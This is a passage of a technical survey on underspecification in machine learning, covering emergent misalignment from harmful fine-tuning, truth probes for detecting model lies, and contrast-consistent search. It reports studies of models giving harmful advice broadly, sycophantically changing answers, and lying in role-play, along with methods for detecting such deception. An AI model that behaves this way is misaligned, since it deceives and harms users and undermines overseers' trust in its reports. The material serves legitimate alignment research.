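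One could apply a loss like that of DivDis or ACE to the adapters' yes-or-no answers on unlabelled text, but Zhai and colleagues did not. Applying such a loss to free text would be harder, because it would have to ignore differences in wording.

### The narrow and general solutions in emergent misalignment

If a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on examples of harmful financial advice, the rules "give harmful advice about money" and "give harmful advice about everything" both fit every example. They differ only on questions about other subjects, which are the target data here. Models often learn something like the second rule, which is why emergent misalignment surprised researchers.

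*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises an explanation by Soligo, Turner and others, in which the general solution is more stable and is easier to learn because it requires a smaller overall change to the weights. Soligo and her colleagues could suppress the general solution by penalising drift from the original model, but the misalignment became general again after a little more training without the penalty. The narrow solution seems to exist, but nothing in ordinary training favours finding it or staying there.

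Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent general misalignment while still allowing a model to learn the narrow behaviour. They used four harmful datasets, on code, law, medicine and security. One method was to minimise

L = L_CE(θ) + λ D_KL(θ, θ₀),

where L_CE is the ordinary training loss and λ is a constant. D_KL measures how far the predictions of the model being trained, θ, have moved from those of the original model, θ₀. With an adapter, this takes little extra memory, because running the model with the adapter switched off gives the original predictions.

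Kaczér and colleagues computed D_KL on the fine-tuning examples. The narrow and general solutions give the same harmful answers on those examples, so the penalty discourages both equally. This is another case of complete correlation. In their experiments, the penalty blocked the narrow behaviour as well as the general one.

Another method, interleaving, mixes in ordinary helpful answers on other subjects, from 1% to 50% of the data. The general solution fits these badly, while the narrow solution fits them well. Randomly chosen examples helped only somewhat and made the model less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore ranked the candidate examples by

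s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the example, L_aligned is the loss of the aligned model and ε is a constant that limits extreme values. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 1.1 and 1.0 scores about 0.1. The first is more useful because it is harder for a misaligned model to reproduce. They also removed refusals, which tended to rank highly and made the model's answers less coherent.

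| Method | Prevents general misalignment | Allows the narrow behaviour | Learns harmless tasks | Stays coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on drift | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random helpful examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
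| Selected helpful examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is Kaczér and colleagues' summary of relative performance, and they do not claim that the method is perfect. Their results show that one pretrained model can learn either rule from the same harmful data, depending on the other examples used in training. A researcher could train one adapter with the helpful examples and another without them to get two predictors that differ in an understandable way.

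But the helpful examples are in effect labelled target data, and someone has to know beforehand that the rules diverge on other subjects. The method also requires knowing what kind of failure to expect, though not seeing a failure on the dataset in question, since the misaligned models used for ranking came from other harmful datasets.

Varying the learning schedule has not been a substitute for that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, looking for runs that beat another run on both training loss and alignment. The largest gap in alignment score between two such runs was 17 points out of 100 on 24 test questions, but about 4 points on 200 ordinary user questions and about 2 on 320 harmful requests. The 17-point gap was mostly an effect of the small test, as with the BERT runs on MRPC, so it is weak evidence of a second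 solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may have reached different solutions that were all broadly misaligned.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how fine-tuning changed the model's activations, which may explain the general behaviour. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated prompts went in similar directions. When they reconstructed the changes on unrelated prompts from the 128 main directions of change on the training prompts, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real changes (1 would be a perfect match in direction). The changes were also more similar for prompts that the model represented more like the training prompts. If a change spreads like this by default, a model needs examples of where the change should not apply, and interleaving provides them.

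However, the description in terms of two rules may be too simple. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow. Training on the answers with the most downvotes caused broad misalignment, and training on those with the most upvotes also did, to a lesser extent. The rule "give harmful advice about everything" does not fit highly rated answers. In these cases, fine-tuning may have weakened the model's earlier safety training without teaching it a new rule.

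*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends on apparently minor properties of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when different judges rate the same outputs, and that the scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. It therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. An adapter that scores badly on general questions may have learned a broad harmful rule, lost some of its safety training or become less capable. It is a rival hypothesis that somebody could choose or reject only if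 it has learned the harmful rule.

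## Labelled truth probes that agree in training and differ elsewhere

An adapter changes the model, so it may also change what the model represents as true, whereas a probe only reads the model's activations. If a language model already represents truth somewhere in those activations, labelled statements might be enough to find it, but many probes fit the same labels.

### How labelled statements produce a direction

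To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on one statement at a time, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and records the activations at one layer for the final token, where the model has processed the whole sentence. Subtracting the average over all the statements makes the constant b in the probe's formula unnecessary. Logistic regression, the most common method, then looks for the direction w that minimises

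Σ −log σ( y_i w · a_i ) + λ‖w‖²,

where a_i is the list of activations for statement i, and y_i is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second term is a penalty on the length of w.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recommend a simpler method, which needs no optimisation:

w = (mean activation of true statements) − (mean activation of false statements).

They object that logistic regression can tilt w away from the direction that represents truth, to avoid interference from another feature that varies in the training statements. They found that the simple difference was about as accurate as other probes, and that changing the model's activations along it affected the model's answers more.

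### Why the labels do not determine the probe

Let v be any vector orthogonal to every training activation, so that v · a_i = 0 for each statement i. Then

(w + v) · a_i = w · a_i + v · a_i = w · a_i.

Adding v to the probe doesn't change its score on any training statement. With 1,000 statements, the activations span at most 1,000 dimensions. If each activation list has 4,096 numbers, at least 3,096 dimensions remain from which to choose v. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used similar sizes, with 700 to 1,400 training statements per task and a model with 4,096 dimensions.

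For example, suppose a probe reads two activations, where the first measures whether a statement is true and the second measures whether people believe it. The two are equal for every training statement, so v = (1, −1) is orthogonal to every training activation vector. Adding v to the probe (1, 1) gives (2, 0), which uses only truth, and subtracting it gives (0, 2), which uses only belief.

| Statement | Activations | Score from (1, 1) | Score from (2, 0) | Score from (0, 2) |
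|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, true | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Training, true | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training, false | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Training, false | (−2, −2) | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| New, a popular falsehood | (−1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Ordinary training would return a multiple of (1, 1), which mixes truth and popularity and labels the popular falsehood as true. The penalty on length favours this probe because (1, 1) has a squared length of 2, while the other two probes have 4. The difference in means also points along (1, 1). Repeated fine-tuning of BERT sometimes led to different rules by chance, but changing the random seed would not produce a different probe here, because the penalised loss has only one minimum.

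The spare dimensions also mean that a perfect training score doesn't show that a probe has found a pattern. If the 1,000 activation lists are linearly independent, any 1,000 scores can be produced by some choice of w, including scores that match randomly assigned labels. The probe therefore has to be tested on held-out statements.

Most of this freedom has no practical effect, because activations hardly vary in most directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimated that their statements occupied fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192 in a model with 70 billion parameters. A vector v that is orthogonal to the target activations as well as the source activations produces a different probe with identical answers. To compare two probes w_A and w_B, Ying and colleagues therefore used

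w_A · Σw_B / √[ (w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B) ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the correlation is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other. The ordinary angle between the probes explained 56%.

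Other differences between probes do matter. Researchers have found several recognisable rivals to truth by testing probes on new kinds of statement.

### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on statements about cities could learn "close association" instead of truth. Such a probe would correctly label "The city of Paris is in France" as true, because Paris and France are closely associated, but it would also label "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

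A probe might also learn to detect probable text instead of truth. For statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama 2 70B gave the statement, but for the negated versions the correlation was −0.63. Negated statements are therefore useful target data for telling the two kinds of probe apart, and Marks and Tegmark added labelled ones to the training set of some probes. They also trained a probe on text that was neither true nor false and varied only in how probable its last token was, to check whether such a probe could be mistaken for a truth probe.

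Negation had already defeated earlier probes. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a model that has two directions. They approximated the activations of a statement on topic i by

μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ_i is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

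In a training set with only affirmative statements, p is always 1, and the last two terms become τ(t_G + t_P). The two directions then coincide completely, like truth and popularity in the example above, and training finds w = t_G + t_P. For a true negated statement, this probe gives a score of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

The probe still works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if t_P is longer, it classifies the true ones as false and the false ones as true.

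*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found all three stages in one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. At layer 12, t_P and t_G each accounted for about 33% of the variation, and in later layers t_G dominated and the probes worked. Bürger and colleagues had examined only layer 12 of a closely related model, so the equal importance they found for the two directions may be specific to one stage of the computation rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth.

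Bürger and colleagues solved the problem by also training on negated statements and labelling each statement's polarity (affirmative or negated). Their method, TTPD, estimates t_G and a separate direction for polarity, then fits a classifier to the two resulting scores. They compared it with other probes on unseen topics and on a harder test, in which an 8-billion-parameter model played roles such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. The table gives mean accuracy and the standard deviation across training runs on different random samples of the same data.

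| Probe | Unseen topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Difference in means | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |

The logistic regression probes performed almost identically on factual statements but varied widely on lies, although the test on lies had only 104 replies. A researcher choosing among the three methods in the table by their accuracy on facts would have picked logistic regression, which was the least accurate on lies. Resampling the training set produced this clear case of underspecification by accident.

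After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. It had presumably found a feature specific to cities. They claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions.

### Cones with up to five directions

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for more directions by testing which ones change a model's answers. They told models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements and searched for perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_k. Adding a direction to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes". Removing it from the activations for a true statement, by replacing each activation vector a with a − (v · a)v, should make the model answer "No". Neither change should have much effect on unrelated tasks. The cone is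 the set of all combinations λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k with no negative λ.

They then sampled 64 combinations from each cone and measured how often removing one turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
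| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

The larger models contained five directions that control the answer, but it is less clear that these directions represent truth. The search rewards a direction that produces "Yes" when added and "No" when removed, and a direction that makes the model agree with whatever the user writes would do both. Other answer words, such as "true" and "false", gave similar results, so the directions are not tied to one token, but they could still reflect a general tendency to agree.

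Yu and colleagues also report that only the first direction in each cone resembles the difference in means, and they take this as evidence that the other directions capture further aspects of truth. In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the other directions have cosines with the difference in means of around one in a hundred million or smaller. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so values this close to zero almost certainly come from the way the search builds the cone. Yu and colleagues have not found a meaning for the individual directions, so a person would have little basis for choosing among them.

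### Alice, Bob and the model's own output

The rival rule is known in advance in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he calls "37 + 15 = 62" true, while Alice calls it false. In a task with pairs of sentences, he predicts a contradiction whenever the second sentence has a negation word, the same shortcut as in the DivDis text experiment.

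Training eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 such tasks produced 96 "quirky" models. Most of the training used rank-8 LoRA adapters.

Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on up to 4,000 of Alice's examples. Alice is always right, so "the correct answer" and "what the model will output" give the same labels on her examples, but they give different labels on Bob's. Five of the seven probing methods used labels, including logistic regression and the difference in means, while the other two searched for directions that treat a statement and its negation consistently.

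They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. A probe that followed Bob's output would recover about 0% of the gap between them. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to each question, recovered 89%. With an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.89, that is an AUROC of about 0.85. When Mallen and colleagues trained on Alice's easiest quarter of the questions and tested on Bob's hardest quarter, the same method recovered 75%, an AUROC of 0.79.

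The probes mostly followed the truth, but this depended largely on the layer. In the middle layers, the activations seem to represent the correct answer regardless of who is speaking, and the models turn it into Bob's answer later. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the output instead, even though the correct answer was still available there. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's final-layer activations had an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, almost the same as on Alice's. Both the truth and the output could be read from the late layers, and Alice's labels were consistent with either.

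Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe's gain in AUROC over 0.5 on familiar data is at least 95% of the best layer's gain. If the best layer reaches 0.90, they use the first layer at 0.88 or above. This rule needs no labels from Bob's contexts, but they adopted it after seeing, in their own results and other people's, that middle layers transfer better. A researcher who hadn't seen those results could easily have picked a late layer.

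The way the models learned their errors may also have helped the probes. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of an adapter reduced the best method's recovery on the hard questions from 76% to 69%, in a comparison that left out the largest model. A small adapter may leave most of the original computation of the answer intact and change only what happens afterwards. A model that had learned to err during pretraining might not have a separate representation of the truth for a probe to find.

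The experiment mainly distinguishes truth from the model's output. It is less able to distinguish truth from popular belief, since hardly anyone believes errors such as 37 + 15 = 62. One task does use a mistake that people make, in which Bob assumes that the most populous city in a region is its capital. But on that task's hard questions the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, a gap too small to measure recovery reliably. Mallen and colleagues consider the possibility that the representation common to all contexts represents a typical speaker rather than the truth.

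Mallen and colleagues also used the probes at all layers together to detect when an answer came from Bob. They fitted a normal distribution to every layer's scores on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions whose scores were unusual. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, although the detector had seen no untruthful examples. The detector does not reveal the right answer, but using it does not require choosing which probe to trust. They note that their design leaves out a harder case, in which a model always uses one untruthful mechanism that happens to give correct answers on every question people can check.

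### Moving probes to other subjects and tasks

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and the quirky models each use a limited family of tasks. *How well do truth probes generalise?* made a broader comparison, training about 1,500 probes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 using eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It divided each probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and late layers, 36% of probes averaged more than 80% on this measure. The best probe, which was trained on questions about what category an encyclopedia article belonged to, averaged 92.8%.

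These percentages are easier to reach than they look. If the best trained probe is 62.5% accurate on a yes-or-no task, random guessing recovers 80% of its accuracy. Readers raised a similar concern in the comments. The author, who had not published the reference accuracies, replied that they had seemed sensible.

The comparison includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, many of them common misconceptions. According to this test, 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% of accuracy elsewhere captured something beyond how likely a statement was. Many still did worse than directly prompting the model for calibrated answers. In the comments, the author doubted that TruthfulQA can separate what is true from what people think is true. Some of its labels are also disputed, and a probe can't be expected to settle questions where the labellers were guessing.

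Transfer fails for several reasons. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark similarly found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in a model with 13 billion parameters but in a common direction in one with 70 billion. A probe that fails to transfer in a small model may therefore succeed in a larger one.

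Harder tasks can also make probes differ. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. With two cities, "exactly 2 of these cities are in France" can be verified without counting, by checking each city. The truth direction also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without that question.

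Truth probes can fail under a shift even within a narrow subject. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested them on medical questions. A change of register left the truth direction largely intact, but negation did not. Switching to another collection of questions harmed the probes more than changing register or specialty, even when both collections came from medical exams.

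### Lies that match what the user expects

Ying and colleagues tested a shift from false statements to dishonest ones. Their factual data covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and a probe trained on any of the five worked well on the others. This generalization failed on two datasets they added. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter model sycophantically changed its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected falsehoods and a true statement counted as the lie.

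Probes trained on facts had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both, close to chance. Fine-tuning the base model into a chatbot seems partly responsible for the low scores on sycophancy. In the same family of models, probes trained on facts, logic, fiction and definitions scored 0.74 on the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 on the chat version.

The second dataset's labels count true statements as lies, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. The factual probes scored near 0.55, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. A probe trained on the second dataset scored 0.28 on plain facts.

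One probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues present as evidence of a general truth direction. Given the labels, this direction must score true statements higher in ordinary prompts and false statements higher when the user has asked for dishonesty. It seems to track whether a statement is what the context calls for more than whether it is true. That may suit someone who wants to detect deception, but not someone who wants to know whether a claim is correct.

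Ying and colleagues then trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process until they had five perpendicular directions. All five classified the statements well across domains. But two probes that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the statements, so these five were closer to duplicates than to rivals. After removing the shared directions, they found others that each worked in a single domain and were near chance elsewhere. Those do represent different rules, but finding them required labels from every domain.

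### What training for disagreement would require

None of these studies trained probes to disagree on unlabelled inputs. Mallen and colleagues trained each probe separately and measured the differences afterwards, as was done in the comparison of 1,500 probes. Bürger and colleagues separated two directions by labelling polarity, and Yu and colleagues required their directions to be perpendicular. Ying and colleagues mention adversarial training as a way to find directions that work in only one domain, but chose repeated removal because it was simpler.

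Training rival probes takes little computation. Bürger and colleagues recorded the activations of about 45,000 statements in less than two hours on one graphics card, and a probe can be trained on stored activations without running the language model again. In the two-dimensional example, a single unlabelled popular falsehood would be enough to separate two probes. Every probe of the form (1, 1) + c(1, −1) fits the training labels and gives the new statement a score of 1 − 3c. A penalty on agreement would push c up for one probe, towards truth, and down for the other, towards popularity.

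In 4,096 dimensions, the same penalty leaves the probes too much freedom. If 1,000 labelled and 100 unlabelled statements have linearly independent activations, a linear probe can fit all the labels and give any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of answers to the unlabelled statements. Two probes could then satisfy DivDis, D-BAT or ACE with arbitrary answers. A researcher would have to limit the probes, for instance by strongly penalising the length of their weight vectors or by keeping only the hundred or so directions in which activations vary most. A thousand labelled statements could then determine the probe, unless truth and its rival also coincide in the activations of those statements, as they do in the example.

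## Contrast-consistent search and the many directions that satisfy it

A probe trained on labels can only learn from statements whose truth somebody knows, and it may also learn the labellers' mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If few other features in a model's activations are consistent in this way, searching for this consistency should find the one that represents truth.

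### Contrast pairs and the loss

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. For each question q, the researcher writes a contrast pair of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations for the last token of each.

The two texts end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. To stop the probe from detecting the last word, CCS normalises the activations by subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from that of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. If one activation is always 5 after "Yes" and 1 after "No", normalisation turns it into 0 for every text.

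The probe then gives each text a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes lack of confidence and is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero. Without the second term, a probe could be perfectly consistent by giving every text a probability of 0.5.

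Suppose a probe that tracks truth assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the "No" version. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The table compares this loss with some others.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
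|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Now suppose that someone adds the word "banana" to both texts for half of the questions and "shed" for the rest. A second probe outputs 0.95 for the "Yes" text and 0.05 for the "No" text when the word is "banana", and the reverse when it is "shed". Its loss is 0.0025 on every question, a twentieth of the first probe's loss on the question about cats, even though its outputs depend only on the added word. The loss measures only whether a probe's outputs for the two texts are consistent and confident, so a probe can achieve a low loss by detecting an irrelevant word.

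The loss also does not determine which of the two answers is "yes". A probe that outputs 0.05 and 0.95 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.95 and 0.05. Burns and colleagues evaluated probes using whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid using labels, based on conjunctions. If one statement is true and another is false, the claim that both hold is false, so it should fall on the same side as the false statement.

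Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

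The result most relevant to latent knowledge comes from UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not simply copying the model's output. The misleading prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so their results don't provide a comparable test.

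### The arbitrary-feature theorem

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Let h(q) be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question. It could be the presence of "banana", or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

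The consistency term is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))² = 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is zero. The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is h(q). A real probe's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can approach zero but not reach it.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the construction subtracts each of the probe's two probabilities from 1, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum of the two probabilities stays the same distance from 1, so the consistency term doesn't change and is still 0.01 in this example.

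This reversal lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02, because the confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by using the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the confidence term. The loss is then 0.02 before and after the reversal.

### What a linear probe can express

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe may be unable to express some of these functions, and that training may not find them.

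The word "banana" shows what a linear probe needs. Both texts in a pair contain the word, so a direction that merely registers "banana" gives both the same score, and the loss is high. The probe instead needs a direction in which the activations depend on the combination of the word and the answer:

| Inserted word | Text with "Yes" | Text with "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

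This combination is called an exclusive or (XOR). If the activations were just the sum of a part for the word and a part for the answer, normalisation would remove the part for the answer and leave the two texts in each pair with identical activations. A linear probe can therefore learn the word only if the language model has already computed the XOR.

A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* points out that truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR, because whether a text is true depends on both the question and the answer that follows it. Excluding all XORs would therefore exclude truth. The commenter also suggests that basic features are more prominent in the activations than features derived from them, and that the case for CCS assumes truth is one of the basic ones.

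Normalisation does rule out a probe that answers "yes" to every question. After normalisation, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average activations, so a linear probe gives both groups the same average score. It therefore can't score every "Yes" text high and every "No" text low.

With a few hundred questions and several thousand activations per text, a linear probe can fit almost any other pattern of answers, for the same reason that a labelled probe can fit random labels. For most datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions with about nine prompt wordings. This gives around 5,400 pairs, which makes arbitrary patterns harder to fit.

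### Inserted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the probes learn in practice. They used two models with 11 billion parameters and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. They also tried two methods that find the main pattern in the differences between the two texts of each pair, without requiring consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters.

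In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means had all been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones on Chinchilla, but with the added words their accuracy fell to about 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead tracked the inserted word with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the inserted word was more prominent.

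In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion of each review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. This happened at every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tried. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

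This does not establish that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the prompt contains both Alice's answer and the answer being tested, so a probe could predict her opinion perfectly just by detecting whether the two words match.

The third experiment avoids this problem because Alice gives no answer to the final question. The task is to choose the topic of a short text. In the earlier examples, Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she does this because she opposes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, while the others gave the actual topic. All the probes did fairly well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers even for companies.

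In this experiment, different random starting points produced two understandable rules that agreed on one kind of question and disagreed on another. This could happen because the CCS loss, unlike the penalised loss for labelled probes, has several minima. If a probe followed its rule without exception, one correctly labelled text about a company would show which rule it had learned. Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which discards the other probes without ensuring that the remaining one is right.

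The probes were sensitive to ordinary changes in the prompt as well as to artificial ones, such as inserted words and opinions. On TruthfulQA, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. A researcher without labels would have no clear way to know which prompt to use.

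CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Scott Emmons, which found that PCA was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' results. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from comparing the two texts in each pair, and little from the consistency requirement.

### Twenty perpendicular directions

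In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested whether CCS finds a unique direction when nobody inserts a distraction. He used the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA and GPT-J, a general language model, and included only datasets on which a probe trained on labels was at least 90% accurate.

After training one CCS probe, Roger trained a second whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 20. On UnifiedQA, with each probe trained on all the datasets together, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second was 91% accurate. Accuracy declined only slightly over the 20 directions.

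Roger also measured untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, their average accuracy was 75%. The evaluation reverses a probe's answers if it scores below 50%. Without that step, the average would be about 50%, since a random direction is as likely as its opposite. But before any reversal, these probes scored on average 25 points above or below 50%, which suggests that the difference between true and false texts is spread over many directions in the activations. In a comment on Roger's post, Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

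Perpendicular directions can give identical answers. Suppose all true texts have the activations (1, 1, 1) and all false texts have (−1, −1, −1). The three axes are perpendicular, but each separates the texts perfectly, so they all express the same rule. Burns thought Roger's 20 directions might also be equivalent in practice. The reported accuracies give this some support, because two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate on the same questions can disagree on at most 17% of them.

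Roger argued that choosing among the 20 directions would take at least 20 bits, because combinations of them also make good probes. Including or leaving out each direction gives 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. But if most of these give the same answers, nobody needs to choose between them. The number of rival hypotheses depends on how many different sets of answers the probes give.

Roger found that removing one direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, left no information that a linear probe could use, so both CCS and labelled probes fell to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature, but two features that always coincide in the data, such as truth and popularity on familiar statements, would give the same result. Showing that there are two would require texts on which they differ, such as popular falsehoods.

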